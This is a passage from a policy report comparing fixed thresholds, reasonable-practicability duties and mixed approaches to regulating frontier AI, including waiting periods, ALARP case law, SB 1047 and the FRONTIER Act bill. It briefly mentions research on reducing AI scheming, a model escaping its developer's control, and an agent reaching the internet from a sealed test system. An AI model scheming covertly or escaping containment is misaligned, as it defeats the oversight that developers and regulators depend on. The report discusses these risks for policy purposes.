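Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over that second job. They accuse these groups of citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker thresholds than older technologies had to meet. They also object that the field has borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering but dropped most of what made them rigorous. Their paper is mainly about military systems, which they think should meet the thresholds that already apply to defence equipment.

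This makes them awkward allies for other supporters of thresholds, many of whom think existential risk is the main reason to have a threshold at all. But their point about legitimacy doesn't depend on that dispute. Under a vague duty, the developer makes the first judgment about how much danger the public should bear, and often the only one before release. Elected representatives at least have to approve a threshold that is written into a statute.

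AI would still need a new threshold, because Starr's limit, applied to a technology with a billion users, would permit 100,000 deaths a year. Regulators of other industries often add a separate limit on single events that kill many people, and for AI that limit would probably matter most.

### Lines that need no estimate of risk

It is unclear whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough to support such limits. Some supporters of rules avoid this problem by choosing limits that outsiders can check against a date or a metered quantity.

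The most prominent proposal is a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlines a federal law with five elements, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, so the speed limit is meant to slow only this activity. Under the terms Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a company that trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

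Applying this rule doesn't require an estimate of the chance of disaster, but someone must decide which models are significantly more capable and when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to set the start date. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days after that, initially ten and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use the model internally only for safety testing, unless the auditor made an exception for a named emergency. Even this version applies only to model families that are "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete its wait, so someone must still judge which models it covers.

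Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period that its chief executive, Amodei, recommends for the law. He says the company may lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters report, links the gap to investors' pressure to keep pace with competitors. This clearly illustrates the supporters' argument, because a company whose leader favours a longer wait chose a shorter one when it had to act alone.

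A clear threshold can still be too weak to achieve much. Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Westover would prefer a wait of six months. The estimates are uncertain and come from a single forecasting model, but they suggest that the length of the wait matters at least as much as the choice of a rule over a standard.

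Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different threshold, under which a company could use no more than 15 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example of an unrestricted company, the share is 64 per cent. They estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI-driven improvements in AI, by about a year. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, since work on safety can also make a model more useful. An auditor could therefore measure the computing easily but would have to argue about how jobs were classified.

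ARI asks for a "rules-based approach" to stopping a model's deployment, but uses the phrase more loosely than this report does. It wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing deployment in the most serious cases, including when a model poses "substantial risks to public safety". The procedure would be a rule, but that trigger is a standard because ARI does not quantify the risks.

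A fixed procedure would still be useful because it protects companies from officials' whims as well as protecting the public from the companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and requested a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which ARI describes as a de facto licensing scheme. Amodei also wants a defined process, to prevent secretive and arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government the power to restrict releases but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

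### What a line permits

Critics object that a fixed threshold permits any risk below it. Developers therefore have a clear incentive to reduce risk to just below the limit and no further, though how often they do so is an empirical question.

Supporters can reply by making the limit strict. Westover compares setting it close to the danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. If the limit sits well back from the danger, as the Berkeley researchers recommend, a model just beneath it should still be fairly safe. But a strict limit also restricts useful capabilities. The knowledge that helps a terrorist make a toxin may also help a chemist develop a drug, and a limit set halfway to human expertise would hold back both. How much useful work is lost depends on what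 the limit triggers, since a demand for stronger safeguards would hold back far less than a ban.

The other reply is that a threshold need not be the only duty. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical government project to build human-level AI, would require staff to report dangerous capabilities well before they reach the level that halts development, so that the people in charge are watching a model before it reaches that level. Amodei would also keep ordinary liability. He writes that obeying AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

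With those additions, a company could stay under every limit and still have to pay for the harm it caused. But the liability that Amodei wants to preserve depends on whether the company failed "to exercise reasonable care", which is a standard. A supporter of fixed thresholds who relies on this liability to deal with conduct below them has accepted that thresholds need to be combined with the kind of case-by-case judgment they were supposed to replace.

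## The case for a duty to do what is reasonably practicable

Supporters of a duty to do what is reasonably practicable would make case-by-case judgment the main obligation rather than the fallback. Their model is British safety law, which has imposed such a duty on mines, factories and nuclear plants for decades.

### From one mine to every workplace

Lawyers trace the test to the death of a coal miner. According to *Reasonably practicable*, a textbook chapter on the phrase, part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him as he walked along it, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably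 practicable" to avoid the breach. In 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide what the phrase meant.

*Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) quotes Lord Justice Asquith's explanation that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must do this before the accident. A court should therefore judge a precaution by what the owner could have known at the time, which offers some protection against the hindsight bias that Korobkin describes. UKOPA's guidance for pipeline operators, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), quotes another passage of the judgment, under which cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

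The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the phrase from mining law to every employer. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and breach is a crime. Courts still use the older cases to interpret the phrase, although the Act's general duties do not themselves give injured people a right to sue. Engineers usually say ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") instead, and the UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry* treats the two terms as interchangeable in practice.

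The change of scope matters for AI. Parliament wrote the 1911 duty for a danger it already understood, falling rock. The 1974 duty is not limited to a particular danger, so it applied to hazards that nobody in Parliament had thought of as soon as an employer created them.

### When a disproportion is gross

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, turns Asquith's scales into a ratio. A firm may refuse a measure if

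*cost of the measure ÷ value of the risk it removes > disproportion factor*

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safety measure is worth taking if its cost is no greater than its benefit. ALARP requires firms to spend more than the benefit, by a factor that rises with the danger. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. HSE calls these rules of thumb. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires a firm to subtract from the cost whatever the measure saves it, such as the expense of replacing damaged plant, before comparing cost with benefit.

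Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A $50 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.6 per cent. It would reduce the expected loss from $100 million to $60 million, a benefit of $40 million, which is $10 million less than the safeguard costs. Four possible laws would treat the release as follows.

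| Legal test | Release without the safeguard | Release with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reasonable practicability, factor of 3 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Fixed limit of 1 per cent | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fixed limit of 0.5 per cent | Forbidden | Forbidden |

With a factor of 3, the developer would have to buy the safeguard at any price up to $120 million. Only the reasonable-practicability duty leads to a release with the safeguard in place. The looser limit and plain cost-benefit analysis give the developer no legal reason to install it, and the stricter limit would prohibit release even with it installed.

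If the figures are right, the duty makes society $10 million worse off. But the developer produces the figures and has an interest in understating the safeguard's benefit. If it concluded that the safeguard would cut the chance only to 0.8 per cent, the benefit would be $20 million and the ratio of cost to benefit 2.5, and the law would still require the safeguard. A factor above one allows for some of this bias, whereas in plain cost-benefit analysis a small error in the developer's favour can be enough to remove the requirement.

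### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought the British test too lenient. A 1989 directive on workplace safety, which bound every member state, gave employers a duty to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work" and did not mention practicability. The Commission first complained to the British government in 1997 and took it to court in 2005.

In *Case C-127/05* (2007), the Commission told the European Court of Justice that an employer should be liable for any event at work that harms a worker's health, except unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control and exceptional events that no amount of care could have prevented. British employers could also avoid liability by showing that a precaution would have cost too much, although the directive's preamble said that safety should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations". The drafting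 history also seemed to support the Commission, since Britain and Ireland had asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause in the directive and the other governments had refused.

Britain replied that the directive required employers to provide a safe workplace, not to guarantee that nobody would be hurt, and that it left each country to decide who should pay for accidents. The government said the defence available to employers under British law was narrow, and that it was objective because courts ignored the employer's own financial position. It also argued that criminal penalties deterred employers better than damages, which an insurer would pay. Britain pointed to its accident rate, which was among the lowest in the EU.

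The Commission lost because it had not proved its case. The court found nothing in the directive that made employers liable without fault. The remaining question was whether the British clause weakened the duty to take precautions. The Commission had conceded that the directive did not require a workplace free of all risk, and that an employer might properly find some risks too small to act on. But it never explained what the duty did require or where British law fell short of it.

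The British test survived, but the court did not rule that weighing safety against cost was compatible with the directive. Its adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had recommended dismissing the case but thought the weighing was incompatible. In his view, employers should have to remove or reduce a risk whenever that was technically feasible. McDonald, a barrister, expected lawyers for injured workers to cite this opinion in British courts. According to Stewart's *The Oracle has spoken* (2007), Ireland kept the phrase "reasonably practicable" but redefined it to match the directive's narrow exceptions, apparently with the Commission's approval.

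The dispute also produced a little evidence about how the duty works. Stewart, writing for Scottish lawyers, says that the defence to the 1974 Act's criminal duty "is hardly ever effective for employers". *“Reasonably practicable” clause flouts the framework directive*, from the European trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS, cites research in which about 1 per cent of the factory inspectorate's accident investigations led to prosecution. Both can be true if inspectors prosecute only the worst employers, because the defence will then usually fail in court. In that case, its failure would be little evidence of what ordinary employers decide is reasonable.

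The accident figures are no better as evidence. ETUI-REHS cites an HSE report that estimated 1,300 accidents causing at least three days' incapacity per 100,000 workers, when employers had reported only 412. It also argues, sensibly, that a country's accident rate can't be attributed to a single clause.

### A duty that follows the price of safety

Supporters like the duty because the point at which a developer may stop adding safeguards depends on what safety costs, not on a figure that a legislature chose years before. In the invented example, a developer that has installed the first safeguard must look for the next one. If another $25 million would cut the chance of disaster from 0.6 to 0.5 per cent, the benefit is $10 million and the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.5, so the developer must spend the money. If the next cut of 0.1 percentage points costs $40 million, the ratio is 4 and the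 developer may stop.

The stopping point also moves as technology improves, much as in Korobkin's example of the safety device. If the first safeguard had cost $150 million when the developer released its previous model, the ratio would have been 3.75 and the developer could lawfully have omitted it. Once the price falls to $50 million, the developer must install it, even though the law has not been amended.

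The duty also requires the developer, who is best placed to find safeguards, to look for them and be ready to justify rejecting any it finds. To write a rule, a regulator has to know which safeguards exist, what they cost and how well they work. Kotowski and colleagues showed that a rule can go badly wrong when only the firm knows its costs.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by researchers at the University of York, makes a related argument about frontier AI. The researchers draw on the engineering of aircraft, reactors and other systems whose failure can kill. They argue that safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves firms to argue how they have met them, and they criticise a proposal to turn such arguments into fixed requirements. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made while designing it, and tests such as firing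 birds at it are one part of the evidence. The York researchers think AI developers have this the wrong way round, because developers tend to test a finished model and call it safe if they cannot find anything wrong.

A reasonable-practicability duty can apply to those earlier decisions. The York researchers propose that a developer first try to eliminate a hazard, then make it less likely or less severe, and finally document what remains and decide whether to accept it. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could begin by considering what to leave out of the training data, before there is a model to test. A capability threshold can also lead a developer to filter its data, but only if the developer expects the finished model to exceed the threshold.

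One of the paper's examples shows how the duty could require more than a fixed limit. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a training method that cut a measure of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A law that set a limit of 1 per cent on that measure would require nothing further. The York researchers suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk. Under the British test, it could do so only if the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the paper doesn't work through that comparison for any real safeguard.

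For a worked comparison, we have to look to a much simpler system. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at HSE, consider a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare leaving every weld to the model, paying an inspector £350 to examine each image, and a hybrid in which the model refers the most suspect images to the inspector. On 246 test images the model did well but passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound. The researchers multiplied the estimated frequency of each kind of mistake by its cost and looked for the cheapest option overall.

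If cracks were the only defect, the hybrid model was the best choice only on projects where more than 87.2 per cent of the welds had no defects. The same model with the same test scores could therefore be acceptable on one building site and not on another. A fixed limit on its error rate would have treated the two sites alike, which is a good argument for judging each use separately.

The method is less strict than Edwards, because choosing the option with the lowest expected cost is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It also relies on information that frontier developers don't have. Di Francesco and colleagues knew the right answer for each test image and could estimate the cost of a failed weld. They assumed about £50,000 for a minor failure, and minor failures make up roughly three-quarters of the total. Nobody has a comparable set of labelled catastrophes on which to test a frontier model.

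The duty is also weak where the best precaution is to wait. Asquith counted time as a sacrifice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that delaying the model for three months of extra testing would cost the developer $2 billion in profit. At a factor of 3, the law would require the delay only if it removed at least $667 million of expected harm, which means cutting the chance of the $10 billion disaster by 6.7 percentage points. The whole chance is only 1 per cent, so the law would not require the delay even at a factor of 10. A legislature that wanted developers to slow down would have to exclude lost profits from the calculation, put a much higher value on the harm, or require the delay by a rule, as Amodei proposes.

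### "Reasonable" in American AI bills

American legislators have tried similar language without the British case law behind it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, initially used the standard of "reasonable assurance". The June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would generally have had to adopt a safety protocol. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or that its safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

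An earlier draft expected developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which sounds close to proving a negative. The June text softened this and added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In August, legislators replaced reasonable assurance with a duty to take "reasonable care". This change points a court towards evidence of how the developer behaved, rather than how confident it was entitled to be that the model was safe. A careful developer might still have little assurance if the science of testing is poor.

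Opponents complained that language of this kind was too vague to follow. This is a fair criticism of the June definition, which required less than certainty but didn't specify how much less. But the same bill required each developer to reduce the vagueness through its own protocol, which had to state its requirements objectively, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance, and name the tests and results that would count as sufficient. In effect, each developer would have turned the standard into its own rules before training began. That addresses much of the uncertainty but not the worry about companies setting their own limits.

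The idea returned in Congress in September 2026. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. The main negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

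Three days later, Rozen added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had not yet published any text. President Trump said the same day that existing powers were adequate, so it was doubtful that he would sign a bill.

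Those powers would let the secretary ask for the developer's reasoning while there was still time to act on it, so developers would face more than the threat of lawsuits after a disaster. How well that works depends on who must prove what and how quickly. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted a more specific approach, in which scientists at the national laboratories would test the most powerful models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological or nuclear weapons.

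A coalition that included ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking that government, rather than the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". A duty of care would meet only part of that request, because Asquith's test explicitly leaves the first calculation to the mine owner.

### Whether "reasonable" means whatever competitors do

Critics fear that courts will judge a developer against its rivals and never consider a safeguard reasonable if nobody has adopted it. British experience partly supports this fear. ETUI-REHS quotes the lawyer Diana Kloss, who wrote of the employer's duty that "the standard is only that of average, not of pioneer". It also reports that employers have used established industry practice to limit their liability in civil cases.

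Courts may ask little about alternatives, as a 2006 case shows. Two men resurfacing a road at night moved a lighting tower that extended to 9.1 metres. It touched power cables 7.5 metres above the ground, and both men died. The Court of Appeal ruled for the employer, which had trained its workers and put instructions on the tower. ETUI-REHS complains that the judges never considered whether the employer could have used shorter towers or laid out the site differently. Nor did the court weigh the cost of prevention, which is supposed to be central to the test.

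This is a fair criticism of how courts have applied the duty, but nothing in the duty itself makes common practice enough. Asquith's test compares the risk with the sacrifice, and what other mine owners do is not part of the comparison. A developer could therefore breach the duty by omitting a cheap and effective safeguard that all its competitors also omit. The breach would be difficult to prove, because someone outside the companies has to know that the safeguard exists and have a credible estimate of its cost, and that estimate will be easy to attack if no company has ever installed the safeguard.

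Common practice is a particularly poor guide in AI. British nuclear operators can usually show that they have met the duty by following established good practice, developed over decades of engineering and inspection. The York researchers note that frontier AI has no comparable industry requirements.

Legislators can reduce the danger by making common practice a minimum, as the June version of SB 1047 did. It counted the safety practices of developers of comparable models as guidance, required every developer of a non-exempt model to follow that guidance, and also required any other measures that were reasonably necessary. Under such a provision, one cautious company can raise the requirements for all the others by showing that a safeguard is feasible and roughly what it costs. Companies might hesitate, however, to introduce an expensive safeguard that would be hard to drop later, although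 they would at least know that their rivals had to pay for it too.

### When the harm has no upper limit

The other serious objection is that no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. Changing the disproportion factor makes no difference, because any multiple of infinity is infinite.

Giving the worst case a finite value makes the calculation possible, but a developer would then have to distinguish between tiny probabilities that nobody can currently tell apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator values each life at $10 million. The extinction of eight billion people then counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $80 million, and at a factor of 10 a developer would have to pay up to $800 million for it. If the safeguard cut the chance by one in a million, the developer would have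 to pay up to $800 billion.

The finite value placed on extinction matters less for deciding which safeguards to install first. If one safeguard removes twice as much of the same risk per dollar as another, it ranks higher whether extinction is counted as a loss of $80 quadrillion or $8 quadrillion. The value determines only how far down the ranking the developer must go. A regulator could therefore require the cheap and clearly useful safeguards at the top without first settling on a value for extinction.

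Refusing to put a finite value on a loss doesn't reliably favour caution either. Di Francesco and colleagues insist on counting the risk of existing practice as well as the risk of the new model. Withholding a powerful model could also have terrible consequences, for example if the model would have helped scientists stop a pandemic. If releasing the model and withholding it both carry some chance of an infinite loss, the calculation favours neither.

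A legislature could instead accept the objection and drop cost from the test for the worst harms. The duty would then resemble the one that Mengozzi favoured for ordinary workplaces, under which an employer must take every technically feasible precaution. That duty would be strict but clear when applied to output filters, secure storage of model weights and careful selection of training data. But declining to release a model is always technically feasible. If the law counts that as a precaution, the duty becomes a ban on releasing any model with even the slightest chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't, a developer that has installed every safeguard known to work may release the model however dangerous it remains.

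## The case for combining rules and standards

Neither rules nor standards suit every matter, so a legislature can use both. It can write rules for matters that officials understand well enough to settle in advance, such as how quickly a developer must report a stolen model, and standards for matters that they don't, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Most current AI safety laws and bills mix the two in some way. They differ mainly in which questions they leave open and who gets to answer them.

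### Principles first, then rules

Schuett and colleagues would combine the two forms over time. They recommend that governments first require developers to follow broad principles for safe development and release, though a few requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how each developer interpreted the principles, while governments urgently built their own expertise. As everyone learned which precautions work, rules would probably replace more of the principles.

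Close supervision is a large part of the proposal because Schuett and colleagues don't trust companies to interpret a principle on their own. They expect a regulator to be better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing a detailed list of precautions.

Under their framework, a legislator works out the most detail that current knowledge can support for each requirement, and may choose less. The legislator also decides who should specify the details, which could be the legislature, a regulator, a body that writes technical standards, or the developers.

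Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices, including securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. On securing weights, a legislator might reason that companies have protected valuable files for decades, so a security agency could already write fairly detailed rules on who may access the weights and how a developer must store them. The rules would need updating as attackers improved, which is a reason to leave the details to an agency instead of putting them in a statute.

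Evaluation is less settled. A statute can require every developer to test a model before release, but if it also fixed the test protocol, that protocol might be out of date by the next release, and developers could train their models to do well on it. For now, developers would probably have to choose the methods, subject to a regulator's objections. So the same law might contain a detailed rule on security and a short rule requiring tests, with a standard governing the choice of methods.

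The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list openly:

- risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are still at an early stage;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information;
- regulators are better at assessing what companies do than at setting detailed rules;
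- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer an approach with more rules. They are right about five of the assumptions. If the risks were stable and well understood, or safety practices were mature, a regulator could write suitable rules. If developers had no special talent for inventing safeguards, we would lose less by fixing the method in law. Rules would also be more attractive if regulators were good at writing them, or if uncertainty stopped developers from planning sensibly.

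The more AI developers' interests differ from the public's, the stronger the argument for settling the requirement before they have a model to sell. If developers wanted what the public wants, a government could safely leave them to interpret a principle, and would have less need for rules or oversight. Schuett and colleagues deal with the conflict of interest through oversight, so their approach depends on how good the overseers are.

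The assumption about expertise doesn't clearly favor rules or principles, because a more expert regulator would be better at writing rules and at applying principles. It also fits poorly with the rest of the plan, which expects regulators with little expertise and little access to information to closely supervise the most technically advanced companies in the world, beginning now. Schuett and colleagues see this problem, so they want outside experts to help and governments to hire quickly. A country that adopted the principles but neglected the hiring would be left with the weakest part of the plan, close supervision by regulators who lack the expertise for it.

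American nuclear regulation, which Schuett and colleagues also discuss, moved from detailed requirements towards principles, so it is a counterexample to the idea that law naturally becomes more specific as knowledge grows. If anything, this history supports starting with principles for AI, because the early requirements failed in the way one would expect of detailed rules for a technology that nobody yet understood well. But it counts against the later step of moving from principles to specific rules. A regulator can learn from experience which rules to write, but it can also learn to judge a plant's overall safety well enough to stop dictating the details. AI regulators might therefore learn a great deal and still have good reason to keep the principles.

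Replacing principles with rules "over time" sets no deadline, and a government that waits for the science to mature may wait through several generations of models. Companies that have built their procedures around a flexible principle will also have reasons to resist a rule that forces them to change. A legislature could reduce the risk of delay by requiring a regulator to review each principle every year and publish its reasons for not replacing it with a rule.

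### Numbers for coverage, judgment for safety

Other combinations use both forms at once. The most common uses a threshold to decide which models are covered, then applies a standard to those models, largely to save money. In the invented figures used earlier, if a regulator had to approve every release under a standard, the regulator and developer would together spend about $11 million per model. If companies of every size released 200 models a year, reviewing them all would cost $2.2 billion. A compute threshold that covered only the 20 largest would cut this to $220 million, and checking which models exceeded it would cost very little. Exempting a model would be a mistake only if reviewing it would have prevented more than $11 million of expected harm.

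The fullest American example is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
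| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months | Publish a safety framework and follow it; pay for a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

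These figures are rules that a company's accountants and engineers can apply without a lawyer. The compute figure includes later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay under 10²⁶ by training a model in stages. The spending figure includes money regardless of how a company records it in its accounts.

The bill leaves an odd gap because a company must exceed both the revenue figure and the spending figure to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or pay for an audit. Yet it might use the model heavily in its own research, where outsiders would see little of it.

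The test for whether a model is safe enough is a standard. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its precautions ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

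The bill divides up the job of supplying the details that fall between its numbers and its open test, much as Schuett and colleagues suggest. Congress would set the reporting deadlines. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The assessors would propose their own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and each developer would choose the risk thresholds in its own framework.

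Even the bill's most rule-like parts require some judgment. The 72-hour deadline is precise, but it starts when a developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. One such incident is "loss of control" of a model, which the bill doesn't define. If an AI agent briefly reaches the internet from a test system meant to be sealed, one company may report it and another may decide that it never lost control of the model.

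The bill is still a proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 and promised "clear rules of the road" for developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. By September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached a vote of the full House.

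Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, after the election results described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

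### Why a beneficial model could skip a cheap safeguard

Under the FRONTIER Act bill, an assessor would compare the benefits of the whole model with all of its catastrophic risk. A reasonable-practicability duty, as in British law, sounds similar but would have the developer compare the cost of each available safeguard with the risk that safeguard would remove.

Write *B* for the model's anticipated benefits and *R* for the catastrophic harm to be expected from it. The model passes the bill's test if

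*B > R*

Under the British duty, by contrast, the model's benefits matter only if a safeguard would reduce them. That loss then counts against requiring the safeguard.

In an invented example, a model will bring $5 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, so the benefits are 50 times as large as the risk. A $1 million filter would halve the chance of disaster, removing $50 million of expected harm. Any version of the British duty would require the filter, but the model already passes under the bill without it.

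The bill's test can also be stricter than a duty to do what is reasonably practicable. A specialised model would fail the test if it brought $40 million of benefits but still carried $60 million of expected harm after its developer had installed every practicable safeguard.

| Release | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Reasonable practicability |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion of benefits, $1 million filter left out | Passes | Fails |
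| $5 billion of benefits, every practicable safeguard installed | Passes | Passes |
| $40 million of benefits, every practicable safeguard installed, $60 million of expected harm left | Fails | Passes, unless withholding the model counts as a practicable measure |

The bill's test permits more risk the more useful a model is, and for very useful models it permits a great deal. If an assessor measured everything in expected dollars, a model with $5 billion of benefits would pass as long as its chance of causing a $10 billion disaster was below 50 per cent. The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and a sensible assessor would give more weight to deaths than to sales, but the definition doesn't require this. The most capable models, which worry people most, are also likely to offer the largest benefits, so the test would allow them the most risk.

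The comparison is also lopsided because it counts all of a model's anticipated benefits but only catastrophic harms. The definition doesn't restrict the benefits to those for the public, so a developer might try to include its own profits. A model that contributed to a thousand separate accidents, each killing ten people, would have no catastrophic risk for this purpose, because no single incident killed more than 50 people.

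However, the test suits decisions about whether to allow a product at all, since people making them naturally ask whether the product does more good than harm. Drug regulators ask much the same about medicines. The test also stops a release when the developer has done everything practicable but the model is still too dangerous for what it offers, a case that a reasonable-practicability duty handles badly. A legislature could impose both tests by adding a sentence to the definition requiring developers also to install any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

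Without such a sentence, developers might still adopt some cheap safeguards because their frameworks must explain how they incorporate widely accepted practices for reducing risk. That would help with a filter that most companies already use, but it would do little for a new safeguard, since a practice isn't widely accepted until several companies have adopted it.

Under the bill, a very large developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, withholding information or missing a report, but the listed violations don't include failing the test. If an assessor finds a model's precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.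 The Under Secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory, but the bill itself doesn't clearly do so.

An assessor has more to lose from the test than a developer does, because the Under Secretary must revoke the assessor's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the test, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan accurately calls the test "the benchmark" for these assessments, since examiners apply it and report on the results. The government can suspend a model only after a separate finding that the catastrophic risk is imminent.

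The bill sets no definite penalty for failing to meet the test that Congress wrote, but a large developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for departing from its own safety framework.

### Europe's presumption and its code

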